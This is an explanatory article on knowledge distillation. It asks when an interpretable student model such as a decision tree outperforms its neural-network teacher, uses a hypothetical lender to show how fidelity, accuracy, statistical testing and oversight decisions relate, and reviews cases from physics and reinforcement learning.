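# When an Interpretable Student Outperforms the Original Model: Which One Should Be Overseen

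## The original, its interpretable student and the question of oversight

In machine learning, a model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. Some models are simple enough for a person to read from start to finish. Others, especially neural networks, combine so many fitted numbers that nobody can follow the calculation. In knowledge distillation, engineers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, called the original or teacher. The student sometimes predicts as well as the original or better, even though it was trained to imitate it. If the student is also readable, the people responsible for the original have to decide how to interpret that result.

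An imaginary lender uses a neural network to decide on loan applications. The network takes an applicant's income, debts, payment history and a few dozen other facts, and outputs a probability that the applicant will repay. The lender grants the loan if that probability is high enough. Nobody on the staff can explain why one applicant gets 0.81 and another 0.64, so they train a small decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions ("Are debts above 40% of income?") in which every path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. This one has seven leaves and fits on a page. The staff then test both models on past loans with known outcomes that they had kept out of training, and find that the tree predicts repayment better than the network.

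The case is plausible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as loan files. In *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (Biehler, Guermazi and Starck, 2022), the best decision tree distilled from a neural network for detecting card fraud nearly matched the network on real data from the French banking group BPCE. On a score that combines the money saved with the rate of false alarms, the tree reached 0.408 and the network 0.412. Trees trained without the network reached at most 0.301, or 0.398 with rebalanced data.

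A neural network can also clearly outperform a simple model. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the applicant, scored 0.734, and a neural network scored 0.792. A lender has to test on its own data whether a simple model performs as well.

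### How distillation works

The lender starts with the network, already fitted to past loans. It then needs a transfer set, a collection of applications to run through the network. These can be the original training cases, but they do not need known outcomes because the network's predictions are used instead. This helps in banking, where known outcomes are scarce. When Biehler and colleagues modelled how much a bank loses on a defaulted account, they had 890,000 defaulted contracts with known losses and 5.8 million contracts of solvent customers without known losses. They used the network to estimate losses for a sample of the solvent customers' contracts.

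For each application the lender records the network's probability, not just its yes or no. Researchers call these probabilities soft targets. The student then trains on them, usually together with the true outcomes where the lender has them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the procedure its name and its usual objective, which Biehler and colleagues write as

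$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,H(p^T, p^S) + (1-\alpha)\,H(y, p^S), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i .$$

Here $y$ is the true label (repaid or defaulted), $p^T$ the teacher's probabilities and $p^S$ the student's. The cross-entropy $H$ is a penalty that grows as the student assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under the target. Training minimizes the total penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part.

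The teacher term pulls the student towards the original's outputs, including its mistakes, but it also carries information that the outcomes alone lack. For example, a borrower with sound finances who defaulted after an accident is a zero in the lender's records, while the network may have given that borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying. A small tree trained only on the recorded outcomes may overfit to that one unlucky case.

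The label term moves the student's predictions towards the observed outcomes. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on this term than on the teacher's. Their explanation is that a small student cannot match every soft target, so it helps if its errors are in the direction of the correct answer. The student learns only from the teacher when $\alpha = 1$, and is an ordinary model trained only on outcomes when $\alpha = 0$.

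The effect can be large. In a test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, while a smaller one trained on the labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, its errors fell to 74. Part of that gain came from information in the soft targets about which digits resemble each other. When there are just two outcomes, as in lending, soft targets convey only degrees of confidence.

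Decision trees need a small adjustment, since the usual algorithms for growing them expect one target per case. Biehler and colleagues mix the two targets beforehand. With the weights named as above,

$$y_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, p^T + (1-\alpha)\, y .$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, an applicant to whom the network gave 0.7 and who repaid enters the training data as 0.76. If the same applicant had defaulted, the entry would be 0.56. Training a tree to minimise squared error on these blended targets produces the same tree as minimising the weighted sum of squared distances to the network's score and the actual outcome, because the two objectives differ only by a constant.

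Once the student exists, the lender can grade it in two ways. Accuracy is how often its output agrees with the true outcome, and fidelity is how often its output agrees with the original's. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, measures a student's error against the original alone, as the probability that the two models give different outputs on a case drawn at random from the population. Fidelity is one minus this error. If $S(x)$ is the student's output on a case $x$, $T(x)$ the original's and $y$ the true outcome, then

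$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr[S(x) = T(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Pr[S(x) = y].$$

Fidelity doesn't depend on the true outcome, so a student can have high fidelity to a bad original. A student that is more accurate than its original, like the lender's tree, must disagree with it about some applicants. Boix-Adserà also cautions against expecting a faithful small tree for every network, because some networks learn functions that no small tree computes.

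### Interpretable to whom?

An interpretable model is one whose overseers can read and follow its whole computation. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives the strict version of this definition, in which a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of such models, applies much the same test and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they pass.

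The cap on size matters because a decision tree can be too large to interpret. Suppose the lender's engineers lift the cap and grow a tree with a thousand leaves. If the tree is balanced, each applicant still passes through only about ten questions, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 1,024 leaves apart, so anyone can trace a single refusal. But to know how the tree treats applicants in general, a reader would have to keep a thousand rules in mind and notice the one that does something strange to, say, the recently widowed. The thousand-leaf tree is therefore not interpretable as a whole, while the seven-leaf tree is. Lipton makes the same distinction between the size of a model and the length of one path through it, and concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

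Larger trees do not reliably buy accuracy either. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, a paper from 2023, *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023), compared trees of depth up to 4 with trees of depth up to 20. The deeper ones were less accurate, and their explanations ran well past the five to nine conditions that the paper takes as the limit of human understanding. (The researchers ran this comparison before they had added pruning, which would have helped the deep trees.)

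In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can follow such models. They asked 1,000 people online to work out a model's output by hand, and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and reported a real effort. Guessing would have produced the right answer about half the time. Of the 930, 717 answered correctly for decision trees, 592 for logistic regressions and 556 for a tiny neural network with three hidden units. The participants then had to work out the output after a small change to one input. For the network, only 499 succeeded, which is no better than chance. On trees, accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. Almost a quarter of the participants therefore failed the first task even on decision trees, the easiest format, though the inputs were labelled with meaningless letters and a loan officer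 would have real names to work with.

The reader's training also makes a difference. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested data-mining experts and students on trees with 3 to 11 leaves. When asked to explain why a tree classified a case as it did, experts were right 96% of the time and students 83%. When asked to discover something about unusual cases, which requires reading across branches, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. People's difficulty ratings rose with the number of leaves, with a correlation of 0.97. These trees had far fewer than a thousand leaves, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large trees.

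Whether a model is interpretable also depends on how much time the reader has. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, point out that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan procedure leaves time for a longer one. A claim that a model is interpretable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader and the time available.

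### Three jobs for one tree

The lender can put its seven-leaf tree to three different uses without changing a single question in it.

One option is to keep the original network in charge and use the student tree to explain it. The tree is then a surrogate and must be faithful to the network. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) describes the standard recipe: generate artificial cases, label them with the original's predictions, and fit a student of limited complexity. It also describes a weakness in the recipe, which is that a fresh batch of artificial cases can produce a tree with different splits even though the original has not changed. The explanation then depends partly on which cases were drawn. Larger batches help, but the number of cases needed to choose between two candidate trees grows with the inverse square of the gap between their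 losses, so halving the gap quadruples the number of cases needed.

The lender can instead replace the network with the tree and use the tree to decide applications. Distillation was originally meant to produce such replacements, though Hinton and colleagues wanted models that needed less computation to serve many users, and their students were themselves neural networks. Banks have further reasons, and Biehler and colleagues mention old computer systems that can only execute simple rules, fraud checks that must finish in a split second, and a regulatory duty to use interpretable models for many purposes. Fidelity to the network has no value of its own in a replacement, so a correct departure from the network is an improvement, whereas in a surrogate it would be a defect.

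The third use of the tree is as a comparator, which requires no change in operations. The lender can treat the tree's test score as evidence that a simpler model would do. The nearest precedent is the audit method in *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), which uses loan scoring as an illustration. The method trains one transparent model to mimic the risk scores of an opaque system and another of the same type to predict the true outcomes, then looks for differences between them. On a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting, the mimic gave weight to the eight features the police said they used and none to the eight they said they did not use. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they held predictive information that the score did not use.

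A comparator need not be a student. Neither Tan and colleagues' outcome model nor Alcarva's logistic regression learns from the opaque system. But a simple model trained only on outcomes may not show how well its type of model can perform. On two of the three public classification datasets that Biehler and colleagues tried, the best distillation method improved trees of the same depth by between two and three points on average; on the third it made almost no difference. A lender that tests only an ordinary tree and decides it needs the network because the tree does worse may have given up too early.

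### Which to deploy, and which to oversee

Oversight means inspecting, testing, monitoring and correcting a model to prevent or repair bad decisions. Even a model with good test scores needs it. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a lower risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

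A similar problem arises in lending. Alcarva's models did not use sensitive attributes, yet the logistic regression had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 for a marginalised group. The ratio compares that group's rate of favourable outcomes with everyone else's, so 1 would be parity. AUC does not measure this disparity, which was worse in the more accurate network, at 0.58.

American bank supervisors treat such checking as routine. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists validation, monitoring and an inventory of models among the guidance's core pillars. By June, regulators had begun asking banks hard questions about their AI, according to a Reuters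 report cited in Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026).

What should the imaginary lender tell them? "We have a tree that predicts better" replies to one question and leaves another open.

One question is which model to deploy. A model is deployed if its output settles or shapes real decisions, even when a loan officer reads the score and signs the letter. Choosing one means comparing candidates on accuracy, cost, fairness and readability, and on how they might behave when the economy worsens. The tree's test result is relevant to this choice, and so is the likelihood that models other than the network and this tree would score about as well.

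The other question is which model to oversee, given what the lender has deployed. It arises even if the lender chose badly. If the lender keeps the network, the staff can test it directly, though they cannot read it, or they can read the tree, which does not decide any applications. How much they can learn about the network from the tree depends on where the two agree, and the tree's better score does not show that. If the lender replaces the network with the tree, the staff can read every rule that decides an application, but the tree learned those rules partly from the network's outputs and may have learned its mistakes too. Whether anyone still needs to examine the network then depends on whether those mistakes are visible in the tree.

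## Why a more accurate student must disagree with the original

Suppose the lender's test of its network and its seven-leaf tree covered 1,000 past applications, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree right | 670 | 70 | 740 |
| Tree wrong | 50 | 210 | 260 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The tree's accuracy is 74% and the network's is 72%. The same table also gives the tree's fidelity. There are only two possible outputs, so when both models are wrong about an applicant, they make the same prediction. The models therefore agree on the 670 applicants they both get right and the 210 they both get wrong. That is 880 of the 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 88%. The other 120 are discordant cases.

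Where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those 880 applicants contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. The tree's whole lead comes from the cases where they disagree, in which the tree is right 70 times and the network 50 times.

### How far apart the two models must be

Let $b$ be the share of cases that only the student gets right, and $c$ the share that only the original gets right. Then

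$$\text{accuracy}(S) - \text{accuracy}(T) = b - c, \qquad \Pr[S \neq T] \ge b + c .$$

With two possible outputs, the second relation is an equality. With more than two, the models can also be wrong in different ways, which adds to their disagreement. Since $b + c$ is never smaller than $|b - c|$,

$$1 - \text{fidelity} \;\ge\; |\text{accuracy}(S) - \text{accuracy}(T)| .$$

A student that is two percentage points more accurate than its original must therefore disagree with it on at least 2% of cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) derives the same limit on how often two decision makers, human or machine, can be right or wrong on the same cases. It follows that a distilled student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* The lender's tree does better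 than the network only on applicants for whom it gets the network's decision wrong.

The disagreement rate also has an upper limit. When two models give different outputs for an applicant, at least one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, which for the lender is 26% + 28% = 54%. From the two accuracies alone, the staff can tell only that the models disagree on between 2% and 54% of applicants. They have to compare the models case by case to find that the rate is 12%.

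The possible range of disagreement between two models narrows as they become more accurate. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, consider two classifiers that are right 90% and 91% of the time. At best, the second keeps every correct answer of the first and corrects some of its errors, so they disagree on 1% of cases. At worst, the second corrects all of the first's errors, which are 10% of cases, but gets 9% wrong that the first got right, so they disagree on 19%. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, apply the same upper limit to a model that nearly matches the best one of its kind. If the best model has error rate $R$ and the other's error rate is at most $R + \epsilon$, the two disagree on at most $2R + \epsilon$ of cases.

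When there are only two possible outputs, the two accuracies and the fidelity determine the whole table. The share $b$ is half the sum of the disagreement and the accuracy gap, (12% + 2%)/2 = 7%, and $c$ is half their difference, 5%. A buyer who sees these three scores in a vendor's advertisement for a readable replacement can therefore work out that it will introduce a new error for about one applicant in twenty, at least among people like those in the test.

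### What disagreement does to an explanation

Disagreement does the most harm when the tree serves as a surrogate for the network. Suppose the tree would accept an applicant because she has low debts and no missed payments, but the network refuses her. Staff who trace her case through the tree will find reasons to approve her, when they need to explain why she was refused. In all 120 cases where the two models disagree, including the 70 in which the tree is right, the tree's reasons are for a decision that the network did not make.

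*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* likewise concludes that when explanations have 90% fidelity, a tenth of them are wrong and nobody can be sure which. The paper gives this as one reason to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

The lender can at least find out which applicants are affected. As Cormier and colleagues note, engineers can measure disagreement on unlabelled cases. The lender could run both models on every new application and send those on which they disagree to a loan officer the same day. If it grants the loan, it would learn which model was right much later, when the borrower repays or defaults. If it doesn't, it would not find out.

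### How much of the agreement comes from imitation

Two fairly accurate models agree often even if neither has learned from the other, so a fidelity of 88% does not by itself show close imitation. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independent models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. By the bounds above, the 55% model and the 95% model can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% model and the 95% model must agree on at least 70%. This higher agreement does not make the 75% model a better imitation, since the models are independent.

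Geirhos and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If the tree's errors were independent of the network's, the two would be right together on 0.74 × 0.72 of applicants and wrong together on 0.26 × 0.28, which comes to 61%. Their score, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the models cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.70 .$$

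A value of 0 means agreement at chance level. A value of 1 is possible only if the two accuracies are equal, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. With a two-point accuracy gap, the lender's tree could reach at most 0.95.

Even 0.70 is weak evidence that the tree has captured this particular network. Some applicants are hard for any model to predict, such as a sound borrower who defaults after an accident, and two models trained on the same loan records will tend to get them wrong together. To check for this, the lender could copy a control used by Stanton and colleagues. Its engineers would train a second network independently, distil a tree from it in the same way, and measure how often that tree agrees with the first network. If the two also agree about 88% of the time, the first tree agrees with its original mainly because both predict repayment reasonably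 well.

Closer imitation made students more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. Stanton and colleagues trained an image classifier to imitate another with the same architecture. With a small transfer set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added synthetic images to the set, fidelity rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When they used a stronger teacher that combined three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly as its fidelity increased.

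*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between a student's fidelity to its teacher and the gains from distillation on small datasets, although no student reached 100% fidelity. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on reasoning problems and found only a weak correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance, and a negative correlation on two sets of arithmetic problems.

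These results are compatible, because fidelity depends on $b + c$ and the accuracy gap depends on $b - c$. Closer imitation removes cases where only one of the two models is right. The student improves if the teacher was right in most of those cases, and gets worse if the student was. A fidelity score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a student is better than its teacher.

### When the output is a number

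Counting yes and no answers also leaves out how far apart the models' scores are. If the lender approves every score above 0.5, then 0.51 and 0.49 count as a disagreement, but 0.95 and 0.55 do not. For models that predict a quantity, such as the loss on a defaulted account, the average distance between their predictions is more informative.

A similar bound holds for this distance. By the triangle inequality, the student's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the original plus the original's distance from the truth:

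$$|S(x) - y| \;\le\; |S(x) - T(x)| + |T(x) - y| .$$

Averaging over all cases, and then repeating the argument with the two models swapped, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,|S(x) - T(x)| \;\ge\; |\text{MAE}(S) - \text{MAE}(T)| ,$$

where MAE is a model's mean absolute error. If the network's loss estimates are off by €900 on average and the tree's by €800, then the two estimates differ by at least €100 on average. The same inequality applies to any student with a numerical output, including a short formula that imitates a neural network in cosmology.

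Under special conditions, a student that disagrees with its teacher is even guaranteed to be more accurate. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) study strong models that learn only from the outputs of weaker ones. They prove that the student's mean squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the mean squared distance between the two. The proof treats the student as the point closest to the teacher within the set of functions that the student can express. It assumes that this set contains the true function and is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

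The lender cannot rely on this theorem. A blend of two seven-leaf trees usually has more than seven leaves, so the set of such trees is not convex, and no seven-leaf tree is likely to describe repayment exactly. Charikar and colleagues relax the requirement of an exact match by adding an error term that grows with the distance between the truth and the best function available to the student, but they still need convexity. In the lender's test, a 12% disagreement produced a gain of only two points.

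### Is the tree's lead real?

A lead of 20 applicants in 1,000 could be luck. If neither model were better, each discordant case would be as likely to favour the network as the tree, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how surprising a split of 70 to 50 would then be. With $n_S$ for the number of cases that only the student gets right and $n_T$ for those that only the original gets right, the statistic is

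$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_S - n_T)^2}{n_S + n_T} = \frac{20^2}{120} \approx 3.33 .$$

Under the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. A common correction for whole-number counts raises the p-value to about 0.08. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the test as a comparison of fixes and breaks, which checks whether the new method repairs more cases than it spoils and ignores the cases on which the methods agree.

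The discordant cases therefore provide evidence beyond the two accuracies. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares two pairs of models on 10,000 cases each, with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6% in both pairs. The discordant cases split 11 to 1 in the first pair and 25 to 15 in the second. The better model leads by ten cases in each pair, but with the correction the p-value is about 0.009 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

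For the lender, a 95% confidence interval puts the tree's true lead over the network between −0.1 and 4.1 percentage points, so the tree could be slightly worse or clearly better. If the staff had decided in advance to test only whether the tree is better, rather than whether the two models differ, they could have used a one-sided test, which 70 wins out of 120 just passes at the 5% level. They cannot fairly choose that test after seeing the result.

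More data would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points, the lender needs about 2,350 applications if the models disagree on 12% of cases, or about 780 if they disagree on only 4%. These figures come from a standard formula that Kotawala (2026) applies to language models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. By the same standard, Kotawala found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on a public leaderboard had too little data to be resolved.

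The calculation so far assumes that the staff tested one tree. Suppose they had grown 20, each no better than the network and each disagreeing with it on 120 cases. If the results were independent, it would be more likely than not that at least one tree would lead the network by 20 or more cases. Trees grown from similar data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but the best tree's score still overstates its accuracy. The simplest remedy is to choose a tree on one set of loans and test it once on another. The staff can also divide the 5% significance threshold by 20 for each comparison, which raises the number of applications they need from about 2,350 to about 4,500.

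A student may also outperform the original because the original was poorly tuned. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Comparing a carefully distilled tree with a poorly tuned network is equally unfair.

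A student can also outperform its teacher without being simpler, as Stanton and colleagues' image classifier did with the same architecture as its teacher. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) attribute such gains to regularization, anything in training that discourages a model from fitting noise. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, learns the dominant patterns in the data first. They showed in simple settings that distillation strengthens this tendency, so the student relies less on the weaker patterns. If the lender's tree outperforms the network for a similar reason, retraining the network with more regularization might close the gap. The lender should try that before concluding that it doesn't need a network.

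The test population is also a problem. The lender knows outcomes only for loans it granted, so the table leaves out the applicants it refused, although the tree would have to judge people like them. Populations also change, and Cormier and colleagues warn that a fixed test set will eventually stop resembling the cases a model handles. The bounds hold for any population, but the numbers in them may differ between populations. Fidelity is easier to update than accuracy, since the staff can run both models on refused applicants too.

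Finally, a model that is more accurate on average can be less accurate for some group. Say that 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed. The tree alone is right on 6 of them and the network alone on 20. Among the other 900, the counts are 64 and 30. The totals are still 70 and 50, but the tree is 14 points less accurate than the network for the self-employed. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, note that a lender's new model can also deny loans to individuals whom the old one would have approved, even if it is more accurate on average.

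### Agreement in output and agreement in mechanism

Suppose the engineers find a tree that agrees with the network on all 1,000 test applications. Its measured fidelity is 100%, and its test accuracy equals the network's. It may still compute its answers from different features. For example, suppose every test applicant who owns a home has also held an account for over ten years, and nobody else has. The network could then rely on home ownership and the tree on the age of the account, and they would still give the same answers on the test. The difference would appear when a long-standing customer who rents applies for a loan. Even before then, a refusal letter based on the tree would name a factor that the network did not use.

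Auditors can draw serious conclusions from such a mistake. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and its readers would wrongly conclude that the original uses race. The essay argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this error about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and inferred that COMPAS did too. The opposite error is just as possible. If the original does use race, a surrogate that reproduces its scores from age and criminal history could hide that.

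Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that always return the same sorted list but reach it by different steps. Even perfect agreement in output therefore does not establish agreement in mechanism. The difference is harmless to someone who only needs the sorted list, because the results will be the same for every input. The lender has no such guarantee, because its 1,000 applications are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and features that occur together in the sample may not occur together in the next applicant.

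Unusual inputs can reveal such differences. On ordinary photographs, people and neural networks both name the object correctly about 96% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also compared them on altered images, including line drawings and images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. On those two sets, people and networks made mistakes on the same images hardly more often than chance would predict. The networks' mistakes closely matched one another.

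The lender can do something similar by making up applications from long-standing customers who rent and from homeowners with new accounts, and running both models on them. It does not need to know whether the applicants would repay. If the outputs differ, the tree is a poor guide to how the network uses those two features. If they match, the staff have ruled out one difference but still have to think of others to test.

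## Cases in which students matched or beat their teachers

In 2020, researchers extracted a short formula from a neural network that predicted the density of dark matter. The formula was more accurate than the network on regions denser than any in the training data. Readable equations and decision trees have since outperformed the networks they came from in a few other tests, mostly in simulated physics and games, but they have also done worse, sometimes much worse. A lender whose decision tree outperforms its network needs to know why. If repayment follows a few simple rules, the tree's lead should last, but if the network was poorly trained, a better network could erase it.

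### A formula for dark matter

Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the overdensity of each of the 215,854 halos in a simulated universe, meaning the fraction by which the density of matter there exceeds the average. The inputs were the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours, which averaged 71 per halo.

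The original model was a graph network with two trainable parts. The first takes a pair of neighbouring halos and outputs a set of numbers, called a message. The model adds up the messages each halo receives, and the second part uses that sum and the halo's own properties to make a prediction. A penalty on large messages encouraged simpler ones during training, and by the end only one number in each message carried information.

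That made the network easier to translate. Cranmer and colleagues used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. They ran it on each part of the network separately, joined the two results and refitted the constants to the true densities. The formula was

$$\hat\delta_i = \frac{e_i}{C_3 M_i + C_2} + C_1, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_j + C_4}{(C_6\, d_{ij})^{C_7} + C_5} .$$

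Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted overdensity of halo $i$, $M$ is mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$, and the seven $C$s are constants. The sum $e_i$ gives more weight to heavier and nearer neighbours. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand.

The researchers then removed the densest 20% of halos, those with an overdensity above 1, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. They got a formula of the same form. These were the average errors:

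| | Halos used in training | Held-out dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network fitted the training halos better. On the dense halos its error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only a tenth.

By the triangle inequality from the previous section, the two models' predictions for dense halos must differ by at least 0.142 − 0.0892 ≈ 0.053 on average. For the training halos, the minimum is 0.018. The formula would therefore be a poor surrogate for the network on dense halos. An auditor who used the formula's error on those halos to estimate the network's would get about 0.09, more than a third below the actual 0.142.

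The formula most likely stayed accurate because of its shape. Cranmer and colleagues point out that common neural networks are made of straight pieces, so they continue in a straight line outside the range of their training data. The formula continues to curve, and if that curve resembles the real relationship, the formula stays accurate further outside that range.

Overfitting may also have contributed. The network's error of 0.0634 was measured on the halos it trained on, so some of the increase to 0.142 could have appeared on new halos of ordinary density too. A formula with seven constants can hardly overfit so many halos. Testing both models on held-out halos of ordinary density would show how much of the increase in the network's error was due to density.

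The formula also only partly imitates the network, since its structure came from the network but its constants came from the true densities. The network mainly helped by making the search manageable. If the formula has two parts with a billion candidates each, a direct search has to consider $10^{18}$ pairs. With a trained network, researchers can search for each part separately and consider only two billion candidates.

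### Equations for a chaotic system

A second case from physics shows how much the choice of test data can affect which model performs better. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps and randomly mixed its three coordinates into ten measurements. They trained a model on the first half to predict how fast each measurement was changing.

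The model first compresses the ten measurements to three numbers. A small neural network then works out how those three numbers change, and a final step converts the result back to ten numbers. The researchers replaced the small network with three equations that symbolic regression had fitted to its inputs and outputs. In a second version, they also retrained the compression step to work with the equations.

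| Mean squared error | First half (training) | Second half (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| Equations | 15.52 | 15.65 |
| Equations, with retraining | 12.51 | 12.66 |

All these errors are small compared with the variance of the measured rates of change, which was about 8,600. But the network's errors were clearly the lowest, including on the held-out half. When the researchers then ran the models on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with equations had substantially lower average errors than the network.

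The network's error was almost the same on the held-out half as on the training half, but this was misleading evidence against overfitting because both halves came from one long trajectory and covered much the same states. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that worked only for that trajectory. The lender's test has the same weakness. Its 1,000 held-out loans come from the same years and kinds of customer as the training loans, so they cannot show which model would do better in a recession.

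The equations reproduced the two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system but differed from the true equations, partly because the network they came from had not captured the dynamics exactly.

In another of their experiments, the student recovered a physical constant more accurately than its teacher. The researchers trained a network on just ten temperature readings, with a penalty for violating the equation that governs how heat spreads. They generated 5,000 predictions from the network and fitted a formula to them. The formula implied a heat-diffusion constant of 0.201, compared with the network's estimate of 0.196 and the true value of 0.200. The right formula is very short, a sine multiplied by an exponential, and a search for short formulas is well suited to finding it.

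Physics is favourable ground for such students, because physicists already know that short equations describe much of it. Nobody has similar grounds for expecting a short equation for loan repayment. (Tan and colleagues also replaced layers of language models with formulas, a much harder setting.)

### Decision trees for control tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy chooses an action at each step of a task, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, took ten trained neural policies, recorded their choices in simulated tasks and fitted a decision tree of up to 1,024 leaves to each. These are six of the results:

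| Task | Tree's reward | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLander, continuous controls | 236 | 262 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

LunarLander, in which the policy lands a small spacecraft, was the only one of the ten tasks where the tree outscored its teacher. The teacher averaged 149 points, short of the 200 needed to solve the task under the standard set by Gymnasium, the software library that supplies it. In the version with continuous controls, a different teacher had reached 262, and the tree did not beat it. The tree scored almost the same in the two versions, 233 and 236, so the difference in outcome came mainly from the quality of the teacher.

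Ringer and Tokic suggest that the weak teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. Another possible explanation is randomness in the teacher's actions. The teacher was trained with PPO, which produces a policy that gives each action a probability and can sample from those probabilities. The tree always takes the same action in a given leaf. If the teacher sampled its actions during the test, some of the tree's lead may have come from removing that randomness. Running the teacher with its most probable action each time would show whether it did.

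A student does not always improve on a poor teacher, though. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled policies whose training had failed, and the resulting trees performed poorly even compared with those policies.

The trees earned 56% and 46% of their teachers' rewards on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, respectively, where simulated robots have to run and walk. A tree gives the same output for every situation that falls into the same leaf, while a network can adjust the force on each joint smoothly. Ringer and Tokic think the trees probably had too few leaves for such tasks.

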